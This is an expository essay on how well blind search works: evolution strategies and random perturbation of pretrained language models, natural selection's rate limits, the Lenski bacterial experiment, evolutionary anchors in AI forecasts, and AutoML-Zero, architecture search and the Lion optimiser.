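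Evolution strategies also damaged other abilities more than GRPO did. When Abdi and colleagues used evolution strategies to train the Qwen model on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell about 10% from its peak and kept falling after Countdown scores had stopped improving. HellaSwag scores stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had.

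All these models had already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text using gradients. Starting from random weights is much harder. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, found that pretraining by evolution strategies needs very large populations. They made such populations practical by building each copy's noise from two small matrices, so the copies could share most of their computation. This made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster.

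They pretrained a small language model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, with 1,048,576 copies per step. It reached 3.40 bits per byte on unseen text, compared with 3.58 for a network of a different design trained by basic gradient descent. Both figures are poor compared with the 50-million-parameter model in Ferreira and colleagues' tuning experiment, which scored about 0.99 before any tuning, although on different text. The result shows that pretraining without gradients is possible, but does not suggest that evolution strategies could match the usual methods at the usual scale.

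### Random guessing around a pretrained model

Gan and Isola (2026) tried an even simpler method, RandOpt, in *Neural Thickets*. RandOpt makes up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and adds random noise to the weights of each one separately. It scores every copy on a small set of practice questions, keeps the best 50, and has them vote on each new question. No copy builds on another, so apart from the vote this is independent random search.

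RandOpt raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%. Another model reached 70% in 3.2 minutes, using 2,000 guesses run on 200 processors in parallel. With the same training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. However, the usual comparison gave RandOpt 50 votes per question and the gradient methods a single answer, and those methods also improved with voting.

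Gan and Isola also measured the success density directly, as the chance that a random change raises accuracy by at least a given margin. This chance rose steadily with model size across Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They compare finding a better model near a small one to finding a needle in a haystack, and describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of better ones. Most of the better models improved on one task but got worse at others.

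Part of the gain was superficial. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers into the required format and 12.3 from correcting wrong answers. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) later replicated the work and retested 20 selected copies of each model on unseen GSM8K questions. In 12 of 18 models, at least one copy still did better than the original, but on average only a fifth of the copies did.

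Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained them without changing any weights. A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a number called a logit, and usually picks the one with the highest. The researchers created each version of the model by adding a fixed random amount to each logit, then selected and combined the best versions as RandOpt does. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 63.3% to 81.3% with 1,000 random versions, compared with 74.7% when they altered the weights instead. Voting over ordinary random answers, without selection, reached 77.7%.

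Much of RandOpt's success on strong models therefore comes from producing varied answers and combining them by vote. Selection mattered more on weaker models, where unreliable altered copies would otherwise make the vote less accurate. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that better models lie close to the pretrained weights, but the accuracy of a voting ensemble is weak evidence for it. The direct measurements of success density are better evidence because they test each altered copy separately.

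### Progress when every copy is worse

Voting cannot explain the results of evolution strategies, because they produce a single improved model. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) examined those runs and found that many of the 30 copies beat the original early in training. Later, almost none did, yet the original kept improving.

If any large random change damages the model, the copies will all be damaged by about the same amount, because random changes in billions of dimensions have almost exactly the same length. The differences between the copies' scores still show which directions are better. When the strategy combines the copies, it takes a much smaller step than any of them did, made up mostly of what the better ones had in common.

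The researchers calculated how much the averaging helps in a simplified model. Each step moves the weights a distance α in the useful direction, however many copies there are. The sideways movement is α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. It shrinks as N grows, but with 7 billion weights and 30 copies it is still about 15,000 times the useful movement.

Dailey and colleagues tested two alternatives on small Sudoku puzzles. Adding less noise produced copies that did beat the original, but training made much less progress because the differences between the scores were too small to distinguish from measurement noise. Following only the best of the 30 copies, with its change scaled down to the size of a normal step, made some progress but less than averaging all 30.

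Success density, the share of trials that beat the current best, is therefore a limited measure of progress. A search that keeps only its best candidate stops improving if no trial beats that candidate. An evolution strategy can use the results of a group of failed trials, so it can keep improving even when its success density falls to zero. For such a method, the second premise of the argument against acceleration, that gains become rarer, has to be about the size of each step rather than how often a single candidate wins.

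### Why pretraining makes a large space behave like a small one

Moving 15,000 times as far sideways as forwards does not ruin the model, probably because only a few directions matter much for the task. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Liang and colleagues (2026) showed that the score curves sharply in only a small number of directions during fine-tuning (further training after pretraining). The sideways movement is then mostly harmless to the task, but it can still harm other abilities, which fits the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed.

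This is the same idea as the effective number of settings in random search. Other experiments also suggest that few directions matter. Gan and Isola cite a finding by Morris and colleagues (2026) that a language model can learn mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) reports that training from rewards needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than training from worked examples. If the number of directions that matter is small, how much extra computation searching by scores takes may depend more on that number than on the billions of weights.

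The number of copies needed also depends on how the score is designed. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) noticed that some researchers had succeeded with a single random change per step while others needed about 30. The first group used a finely graded score based on the probability the model gave to the correct text, while the second marked each answer right or wrong. With right-or-wrong marks, two copies often get the same total, and comparing them then doesn't show which way to change the model. As with the strings of bits, a score that registers small improvements saves many trials.

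Gan and Isola studied how pretraining creates these conditions in a much smaller network. The network's task was to continue simple curves, such as waves and straight lines. They looked for random changes that made it better at continuing a particular straight line. Without pretraining, small changes had almost no effect on its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, random changes produced many different plausible continuations, some of which fitted the line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so random changes could hardly improve it. Random changes were useful only when the network had already learned a variety of behaviours.

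Success density rose with model size, which conflicts with the premise that gains become rarer as a system improves. But the larger models got their higher density from pretraining with gradients, not from blind search. Within a single run of an evolution strategy, the fraction of better copies fell as the model improved. RandOpt's gains also levelled off as the number of guesses and the size of the model grew. Gan and Isola suggest that further improvement may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good models may again be very rare.

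## Natural evolution as evidence on the speed of blind search

Natural selection has been running for about 3.85 billion years, and it produced the human brain without any model of why brains work. In the debate over blind search, some people cite its slowness as evidence that undirected search takes too much computation to be useful, while others cite its results as evidence that such a search can eventually reach general intelligence.

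Each organism is a trial. Mutation and recombination generate the candidates, and the number of surviving offspring, which biologists call fitness, is the score.

### How a mutation spreads

A beneficial mutation has an advantage s if its carriers have 1 + s times as many offspring as other organisms. Most beneficial mutations still disappear, because each starts in a single organism, which may by chance leave no offspring. In a large population, a beneficial mutation's chance of spreading to every organism is about 2s. This rule goes back to Haldane (1927), and Yudkowsky uses it in his essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*.

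The factor of two comes from a short calculation. Suppose each carrier passes the mutation to a number of offspring that follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent chance events) with a mean of 1 + s. Let p be the chance that the line of carriers never dies out. The line dies out only if every offspring's line does, so 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p). When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s.

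A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large for a mutation, has a 6% chance of spreading. Natural selection loses 94% of such improvements, whereas the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm keeps every improvement it finds.

A mutation that does spread takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach the whole population, where N is the population size and s is the mutation's fitness advantage. While carriers are rare, their number grows by a factor of 1 + s per generation, so they take about ln(N)/s generations to become common. Replacing the last non-carriers takes about as long again. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, this takes about 768 generations in total.

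The mutation can take even longer to appear than to spread. Yudkowsky considers a population of a million in which each DNA base has a one in 100 million chance of being miscopied per generation. A given mutation then appears about once every 100 generations. Each time, it has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, so it takes about 1,700 generations for a successful copy to appear and another 900 for it to spread. At 25 years per generation, changing a single base takes about 65,000 years.

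Mutations that depend on each other take longer to evolve. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to organisms that also carry mutation A. While only 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%, so B usually does not spread until A is common. But unrelated mutations can spread at the same time, so the time one mutation takes to spread does not determine how much a population can gain per generation.

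### A speed limit that failed in simulation

In 2007 Yudkowsky tried to calculate that total in the post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection keeps one child in eight, which is 3 bits of information because each bit halves the possibilities. Yudkowsky estimated that mammals get roughly 1 bit per generation, split among all the genes in the population.

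He then calculated how large a genome this could protect from copying errors. He assumed every harmful mutation causes one death on average. A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while one that adds a 0.01% risk of death spreads to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one of them. With one error per 100 million bases, he concluded that 1 bit of selection could maintain about 100 million meaningful bases. Each base holds 2 bits, so the design of a human being would have to fit in 25 megabytes. The whole genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes, so nearly all of it would be junk.

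Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check the argument, and the results did not match it. In the simulation, each pair of parents had four children and the fitter half survived. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who rewrote the program, reported that the amount of information selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and advised readers not to cite his calculation.

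A later page by Yudkowsky and others, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, explains the mistake. Even if each mutation causes one death, one death can remove many mutations, because the organisms that die tend to carry more of them than average. If organisms carry M harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the less fit half carries about √M more than the fitter half, so removing the less fit half lowers the average by about √M in one generation.

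In a genome with G meaningful bases and an error rate of μ per base, selection can keep up with new errors as long as their number per generation, μG, does not exceed about √G, so G can be as large as 1/μ². At one error per 100 million bases, the limit would be 10^16 bases, over three million times the size of the human genome. This is not a realistic estimate for mammals, because it assumes that selection always removes exactly the least fit half, but it shows that the 25-megabyte limit does not follow from the argument. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives a figure of at least 49 megabytes on what it calls a naïve interpretation, in which 7% of the genome carries information.

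### How recombination changes the rate

The physicist David MacKay had already published a model in 1999 that gives a similar square-root result. Each organism has a genome of G bits, and its fitness is the number of good bits, as in the OneMax problem used to study evolutionary algorithms. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination. For a genome of 100 million bits, √G is 10,000.

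The difference comes from variation among the children. In a population of random genomes, the number of good bits varies between organisms by about √G, so removing the less fit half raises the average by an amount of the same order. When the survivors recombine, their children inherit different mixtures of good bits and again vary by about √G, so selection can repeat the gain. Without recombination, selection soon uses up the differences between families. New variation then comes only from mutation, which does more harm than good once most bits are right.

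Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, disputes that the model applies to any real organism. In 1995 he had derived a limit of about log₂(n/2) bits per generation for parents with n offspring, with or without sexual reproduction, and Yudkowsky's calculation started from that result. Worden's main objection is that fitness is not a sum of separate contributions from each bit. A protein's function depends on how the whole molecule folds, and a series of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails.

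This objection is strongest when a single fault can ruin the whole organism. If each fault instead multiplies fitness by a factor such as 0.99, the organism with the fewest faults is still the fittest, and selecting the top half would leave exactly the same survivors as in MacKay's model. When several parts have to be right together, recombination may break up a working combination. The actual rate therefore depends on how genes interact, just as the speed of an evolutionary algorithm depends on its scoring rule.

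Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They define information as the degree to which selection changes the likely outcomes of evolution, compared with mutation and chance alone. The gain per generation is at most

k·N·C

where N is the population size and C measures, in bits, how unequal the organisms' chances of reproducing are. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The older limits allowed only about C bits, so the new one is larger by a factor of about N.

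| Result | Main assumption | Greatest gain per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Worden | A fixed number of offspring per pair | log₂(n/2) bits |
| MacKay, mutation only | Good bits add up | About 1 bit |
| MacKay, with recombination | Good bits add up | Order √G bits |
| Hledík and colleagues | No particular form of gene interaction | k·N·C bits |

A population can approach the new limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Under strong selection, it may gain as little as 1 bit per unit of C. Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 with C at 0.03 could gain 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They doubt this happened, since some selection was probably strong and its direction probably changed over time. Yudkowsky also observed that species do not appear to gain thousands of bits per generation.

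For a computer search, the gain per trial matters more than the gain per generation. When half of the organisms fail to reproduce and the rest reproduce equally, C is 1 bit, so a sexual population can gain at most about 2 bits per organism. Hledík and colleagues point out that the number of candidates a genetic algorithm scores determines how much computation it needs, and that their limit rises in proportion to this number. Recombination can therefore let a large population gain much more information per generation, but each trial still supplies only a little.

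### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

These limits apply to information, and a bit of information might improve an organism a great deal or hardly at all. The best measurements of improvement come from an experiment in which Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolving in the same conditions. Every day, the researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The group freezes samples every 500 generations so it can revive old bacteria and compare them with their descendants.

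To measure fitness, the researchers grow two strains together and divide one growth rate by the other. Over the first 50,000 generations, two simple curves fitted the average fitness w reasonably well. One was a hyperbola that levels off at about 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The other was a power law with no upper limit:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

where t is the number of generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested both curves on the next 10,000 generations, using more than 1,100 new competitions. From generation 40,000 to 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The nine populations they could measure gained 5.1% on average, and all nine improved.

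Fitness was therefore still rising, but much more slowly than at the start. According to the power law, fitness rose by 46% in the first 10,000 generations and by less than 2% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. If this law continued to hold, the bacteria would reach twice their ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, or 120 years, and four times its fitness after 422 million generations, or about 175,000 years.

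Differentiating the power law gives a rate of gain proportional to w^(−9.5), so the returns exponent r is about −9.5. A 10% increase in fitness therefore cuts the rate of further improvement by about 60%. This is strong evidence that a blind search can keep improving for a very long time while slowing down sharply.

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes two causes of the slowdown that together produce a power law in a simple model. First, the same mutation tends to help a fit bacterium less than an unfit one. Second, lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and the losing lineage's mutations disappear with it. The bacteria reproduce asexually, so they cannot combine mutations from different lineages as MacKay's sexual organisms can.

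*The stagnation paradox* points out that the fitness figures describe success in competition, and that the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* and found that the general trend is the same whether fitness is measured per generation or per daily cycle, although the choice of measure did change which population was the fittest.

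A more important limitation is that the experiment fixes the number of generations per day. Bacteria that grow faster use up the glucose sooner, but they still multiply only a hundredfold before the next transfer, so their faster growth does not produce more trials. A computer search that found faster training code could use it to run more trials. The experiment therefore measures the returns to blind search when success cannot increase the rate of trials.

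### Whether evolution improved its own method

Evolution might also speed up by changing how it generates variants. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky argues that this has hardly ever happened. Natural selection built cats and butterflies, but mutation and selection kept working in much the same way. He counts sex, cells and DNA as exceptions, and argues that each was important enough to begin a new era in the history of life.

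Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce useful variation, and there is good evidence that it itself evolves. Recombination is the largest example. In MacKay's model, it makes evolution up to 10,000 times faster for a genome of 100 million bits. Gene duplication is another example, because a spare copy of a gene can acquire a new function while the original keeps its old one. In the comments on his 2007 post, Yudkowsky agreed that copying lets complex proteins evolve faster than one would expect from counting their bases.

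The bacteria provide more direct evidence. The mutation rate rose about a hundredfold in three of the nine measured populations. In Lenski and colleagues' data, these three were fitter than the other six at every time point tested. Another population had the lowest fitness and the smallest recent gains, so its earlier mutations may have left it with fewer ways to improve.

Woods and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived frozen samples of competing strains from an early stage of the same experiment. The strains that later took over had originally been less fit than the strains they replaced. When the researchers let both evolve again from these samples, the eventual winners usually improved more. Selection had favoured a lineage with more potential to improve, although that potential gave no individual bacterium an advantage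 before the improvements arose.

The third premise of the argument against acceleration, that what a search finds does not improve its next proposals, is therefore false for natural selection. But a hundredfold increase in the mutation rate gave those bacterial populations an advantage of only a few per cent. They still followed the general pattern of slowing gains, because the faster supply of mutations did not make up for the growing difficulty of further improvement.

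Yudkowsky also believes that evolution's products improved at an accelerating rate even while its method stayed almost the same, because each innovation made others possible. Eyes, for example, are more useful to an animal that can move. If he is right, acceleration does not require a better search method. But he does not measure this acceleration, and he describes his argument as reasoning by analogy.

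His best example is human intelligence. He argues that selection on our ancestors was roughly constant, and that equal steps in intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially more time. The human brain expanded greatly over two million years, or about 80,000 generations, so under Worden's limit of 1 bit per generation it could have gained at most 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) of new design in that time. The limit is disputed, but the example shows that a slow gain in information could still produce a rapid gain in ability.

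### Evolution in forecasts of AI

Some forecasters have used evolution to estimate how hard it is to build a general intelligence. The basic argument is that a blind process produced one, so engineers should be able to build one too, if necessary by imitating that process on computers. The computer scientist Jeff Clune draws on the same precedent in his proposal for AI-generating algorithms, which would search for general AI automatically.

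Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and identified a selection effect. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never evolves elsewhere. Evolution on Earth may therefore have been extraordinarily lucky, in which case a computer simulation of similar size would probably fail to produce intelligence.

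Shulman and Bostrom replied partly with evidence from animals such as octopuses and crows, which evolved complex behaviour separately from the human line. Human observers would exist whether or not those animals had become clever, so the animals' abilities are less subject to the selection effect. This evidence suggests that many of the steps towards intelligence are not especially improbable, but it doesn't cover the last steps, which only humans took.

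In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used the analogy to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Her evolution anchor adds up the computation performed by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans, about 10^41 arithmetic operations. It was the largest of her six estimates, and she gave it a weight of 10%. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

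The total could overestimate or underestimate what engineers would need. It could be too high because it counts every worm and insect, although natural selection rarely favored intelligence and engineers could select for it directly. It could be too low because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings, which already existed in nature. The selection effect also means that a typical repetition of evolution might take much longer than the one that produced us.

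In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) observed that nobody had evolved substantial software from scratch without human help. He considered several explanations and concluded that doing so would require far more computation than was available. Part of the difficulty is probably that most random changes break a program completely, which leaves few intermediate steps to reward.

Cotra's total and Yampolskiy's explanation both concern how much computation blind search needs, so they support the first premise of the argument against acceleration, that each gain takes very many trials. They do not determine the returns exponent, because the total would be the same whether the search spent most of its 10^41 operations on the first simple nervous systems and then sped up, or slowed down all the way to human intelligence.

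## What undirected search has discovered in machine learning

*AutoML-Zero*, by Real, Liang and colleagues at Google (2020), evolved small programs that learn, starting from empty programs, two years after Yampolskiy observed that nobody had evolved substantial software from scratch. Its search used only elementary mathematical operations, whereas ordinary AutoML starts from parts that engineers have already designed, such as neural network layers. This makes *AutoML-Zero* the cleanest test of what undirected search can find in machine learning.

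### A search that starts from arithmetic

Each candidate in AutoML-Zero is a program with three parts. Setup runs once and stores starting values in memory. Predict reads an example, such as the numbers that make up an image, and produces an answer. Learn receives the correct answer and can change the values in memory to improve later predictions. The memory holds a few numbers, vectors and matrices, and each instruction applies one operation to chosen places in it.

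The 65 operations included addition, sine, matrix multiplication and drawing a random number. The researchers picked operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives, so a program that trained with gradients had to include its own instructions for computing them.

To score a program, the search runs Predict and Learn in turn on a set of training examples, then switches Learn off and checks the program's answers on new examples. In most experiments, the task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and frogs, in tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. The researchers compressed each photograph from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256 so that each test took less computation.

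The search is an evolutionary algorithm with ageing. In the main experiments it kept a population of 100 programs, all empty at the start, and repeated four steps:

1. Delete the oldest program.
2. Pick ten programs at random and find the best of them.
3. Copy that program.
4. Usually, mutate the copy, then add it to the population.

Step 2 is called tournament selection. Because of step 1, even the best program survives only through its copies. A mutation inserts or deletes one instruction, rewrites a whole part at random, or changes one argument of one instruction. None of these changes depends on why a program scored well, so the search is strictly undirected.

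The search tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, largely because the tasks were small. It also recorded each program's first 20 predictions as a fingerprint, and if an earlier program had the same fingerprint, it reused the old score. This made the search four times faster. Abandoning weak programs partway through training made it another five times faster.

The largest runs used 10,000 cores for five days, or 432,000 seconds. At the stated speeds, that comes to between 9 trillion and 43 trillion candidates per run, which is a calculated figure rather than a published count. The search did not test every candidate in full, because it skipped duplicates and stopped many others early.

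### How rare a working program is

Real and colleagues measured success density by generating random programs and counting the acceptable ones. A program was acceptable if it had a lower error than a hand-written one trained by gradient descent. Their easiest tasks included linear regression, which means predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They simplified this task further by fixing the length of each part of the program and allowing only the necessary operations.

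About one random program in 10 million passed. At 10,000 programs per second, a single core would find one about every 17 minutes. But Real and colleagues report that good programs for a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10^12, and finding one of those at the same speed would take about three years on average.

Evolution was only five times as efficient as random search on linear regression. Each evolutionary run tested 10,000 programs, and about one run in 200 succeeded. Evolution's advantage grew as the tasks became harder, and random search found no successful programs once the data were nonlinear. The bit-string problems show the same pattern.

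The researchers also ran the search at three sizes, using a simplified set of operations. The table gives the average accuracy of each run's best program on unseen image tasks and the share of runs that beat a plain neural network.

| Cores | Average best accuracy | Runs that beat a plain neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 71.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 73.8% | 53% |

The first 90 extra cores added 0.9 percentage points and the next 900 added 2.4, so the gain per added core fell by almost three-quarters. This fits the premise that gains become harder to achieve. But the gain per tenfold increase in cores rose, which is better than the logarithmic returns in the argument Yudkowsky described. Three sizes are too few to establish a law, and accuracy is only one possible scale for measuring the gains.

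### What evolution built

In one experiment, the data came from passing random inputs through a two-layer neural network with random weights, called the teacher. The search had to find a program that predicted the teacher's outputs. When there was only one teacher, evolution found the right formula and wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants. With many teachers, up to 100, no single set of constants could work, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation.

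This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had fixed the program's length and allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs. The search still had to arrange those operations, but it did not have to select them from a large set.

The main experiment removed those restrictions. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, and programs could grow or shrink. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of image classes that the search had not used. The researchers then tested the best program on full-size images. The table compares its accuracy with that of two hand-designed methods.

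| Image collection | Linear classifier | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

On CIFAR-10, the researchers tuned the hand-designed methods with as much computation as they had spent on finding and tuning the evolved program, so the comparison was fair to those methods. The comparison left out the best methods of 2020. Good image classifiers used convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and programs in the search space could not express it.

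The evolved program computes its gradients correctly and combines four known techniques. To measure how much each mattered, the team removed them one at a time and retuned the program. Accuracy fell by 4.11 points without a running total of past weights, 1.46 without a step that multiplies two versions of the input together, 1.20 without rescaled gradients, and 0.16 without added noise.

Evolution also adapted programs to different conditions. Starting from a working neural network, Real and colleagues ran 30 searches in which programs had only 80 training examples, and 8 evolved a form of added noise that helps prevent memorisation, compared with none of the 30 searches with 800 examples. When programs had little time to train, all 30 searches evolved a learning rate that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 when there was more time. With ten classes of image instead of two, 24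 of 30 searches evolved a learning rate calculated from the average of the network's weights, though the researchers do not know why this helps.

### The work that people still did

The evolved programs needed manual changes before they worked on larger images. Many of them had no fixed learning rate and instead calculated one from another quantity, such as the length of a certain vector, that happened to be about the right size on the small tasks. On full-size images that quantity was different, and accuracy could drop dramatically. The researchers had to read the code and replace each of these calculations with a constant. They then tuned the constants by random search, which took a few hundred trials for the best program.

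Understanding the programs also took effort. Software removed the instructions that had no effect on the output. The researchers then looked for pieces of code that had evolved independently in several runs, deleted them to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see whether it rose.

People also improved the search. With 1,000 cores, the most basic version never produced a program that beat the plain neural network. The researchers added exchanges of programs between cores, the check for duplicates, a second set of images and the early stopping of weak programs, and the success rate rose to 53%. Nothing evolution discovered made the search faster or its mutations better. AutoML-Zero therefore fits the third premise of the argument against acceleration.

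### Why random search does well at finding architectures

A far larger share of candidates succeed in architecture search, where each candidate is a different way to connect standard parts of a neural network. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search on two standard problems and found that it did almost as well as much more complicated methods.

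The first problem was to design a cell, a small block that a language model applies to each word in turn. Each of the cell's eight nodes takes its input from an earlier node or from the cell's own input, and applies one of four simple functions. This allows about 2.6 billion different cells. Li and Talwalkar tried just over 300 at random, dropping the weak ones early. The search took two days on one graphics processor.

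The results are in perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The best random cell scored 56.4. The published score for ENAS, a well-known method that trains a second network to propose cells, was 56.3, and DARTS, which uses gradients to choose the connections, had scored 55.7. Random search had looked much worse in earlier papers because the researchers had tried so few random cells, only one in the comparison with ENAS and eight in the comparison with DARTS.

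On the second problem, classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs into all ten classes, the gaps were also small.

| Method | How it chooses candidates | Average test error | Days of computation on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| NASNet-A | A trained controller | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | Gradients | 2.78% | 10 |
| Random search with shared weights | At random | 2.85% | 9.7 |
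| Random search with early stopping | At random | 3.03% | 9 |
| Earlier random baseline, 24 candidates | At random | 3.29% | 4 |

The first two methods searched a different space, so only the other four are directly comparable. Sharing weights avoids training each candidate from scratch. Results also varied noticeably by chance. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with shared weights, its error averaged 2.92% over six runs. On the language problem, the first run scored 55.5 and the second 56.5, a larger difference than the gap between DARTS and random search with early stopping. Most papers in the field had reported a single run.

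Random search did well because experts had designed the space so that most candidates were reasonable. Every cell is built from functions that suit neural networks, and backpropagation trains whichever cell the search picks. Hand-designed networks were also competitive. An older language model reached 56.3 after its settings were tuned automatically, and another reached 54.4, better than any cell found by search. Even a poor search method will find a good design when most of the options are good, so these results are weak evidence of how well undirected search works in a space that nobody has prepared.

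Better search spaces also greatly reduced the computing power needed for search. Real and colleagues note that comparable experiments went from needing hundreds of graphics processors to needing one in two years. People made this improvement by redesigning what the search had to do.

### Discoveries that practitioners adopted

Evolved architectures were briefly among the best available. AmoebaNet-B had about the same CIFAR-10 error as the hand-designed network Shake-Shake but used 2.8 million weights instead of 26 million. By the early 2020s, the leading image models were transformers, a kind of network that people had designed to translate text.

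In 2017, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le used a search to find Swish, an activation function that Meta's Llama language models still use in their layers. An activation function is the simple nonlinear step that a network applies between layers. Swish multiplies each number by a fraction that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the number increases. The search was partly exhaustive and partly guided by a trained controller, so it was not strictly undirected. Other researchers had already proposed the same function under another name.

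The best example of an adopted discovery from evolutionary search is the optimiser Lion. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. To find Lion, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved programs much as AutoML-Zero did, but started from AdamW, the optimiser most engineers already used, and gave every program the gradients.

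AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large gradients do not take huge steps. Lion keeps only one running average, m, which halves the memory that these averages need. At each step, with gradient g, it does the following:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

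Here w is the weight, η is the learning rate, and λ sets the strength of a small pull towards zero. The sign function gives +1 or −1, so apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only the direction.

The evolved code shows how the search got from AdamW to Lion. AdamW divides by the square root of an average of squared gradients. With a few changes to that code, the evolved program instead divides a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the sign. The researchers then removed unnecessary steps, including an arcsine, to get Lion.

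Starting from AdamW made a great difference. The best of more than two million randomly generated programs was still far worse than AdamW. Each evolutionary run generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but needed to test only 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the others were duplicates. A test could take up to 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips, and the whole project used about 3,000 chip-days. The project ran a tiny fraction of the trillions of trials in AutoML-Zero, but each trial took far more computation.

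The runs also slowed, which fits the second premise, that gains become rarer. By the end of a run, about 90% of new programs were equivalent to one the search had already scored. Progress levelled off after about 300,000 programs, though restarting from the best program so far produced some further improvement.

### How well Lion has held up

Chen and colleagues reported large gains from Lion in some areas. Without training on ImageNet's labels, a model that matches images to text reached 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion, up from 85.7% with its existing optimiser. The previous record was 86.3%. Lion also matched the results of other optimisers with up to five times less computation in pretraining image classifiers, and up to 2.3 times less in training image generators. Google has used Lion to train the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click.

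Lion's advantage on language models was less certain from the start. The researchers reported that it cut computation by up to half, but its difference from AdamW was not statistically significant on some large text and image-text data sets. Lion also gained less when each training step used a small batch of examples.

Other teams have had mixed results. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes two comparisons that disagree. Lion's developers found that it beat AdamW on language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights. The developers of Sophia, a rival optimiser designed by people, trained a model with 355 million weights and found that AdamW did slightly better than Lion, and Sophia did better than both. As the paper points out, researchers know their own optimiser best and may tune it better than the ones they compare it with.

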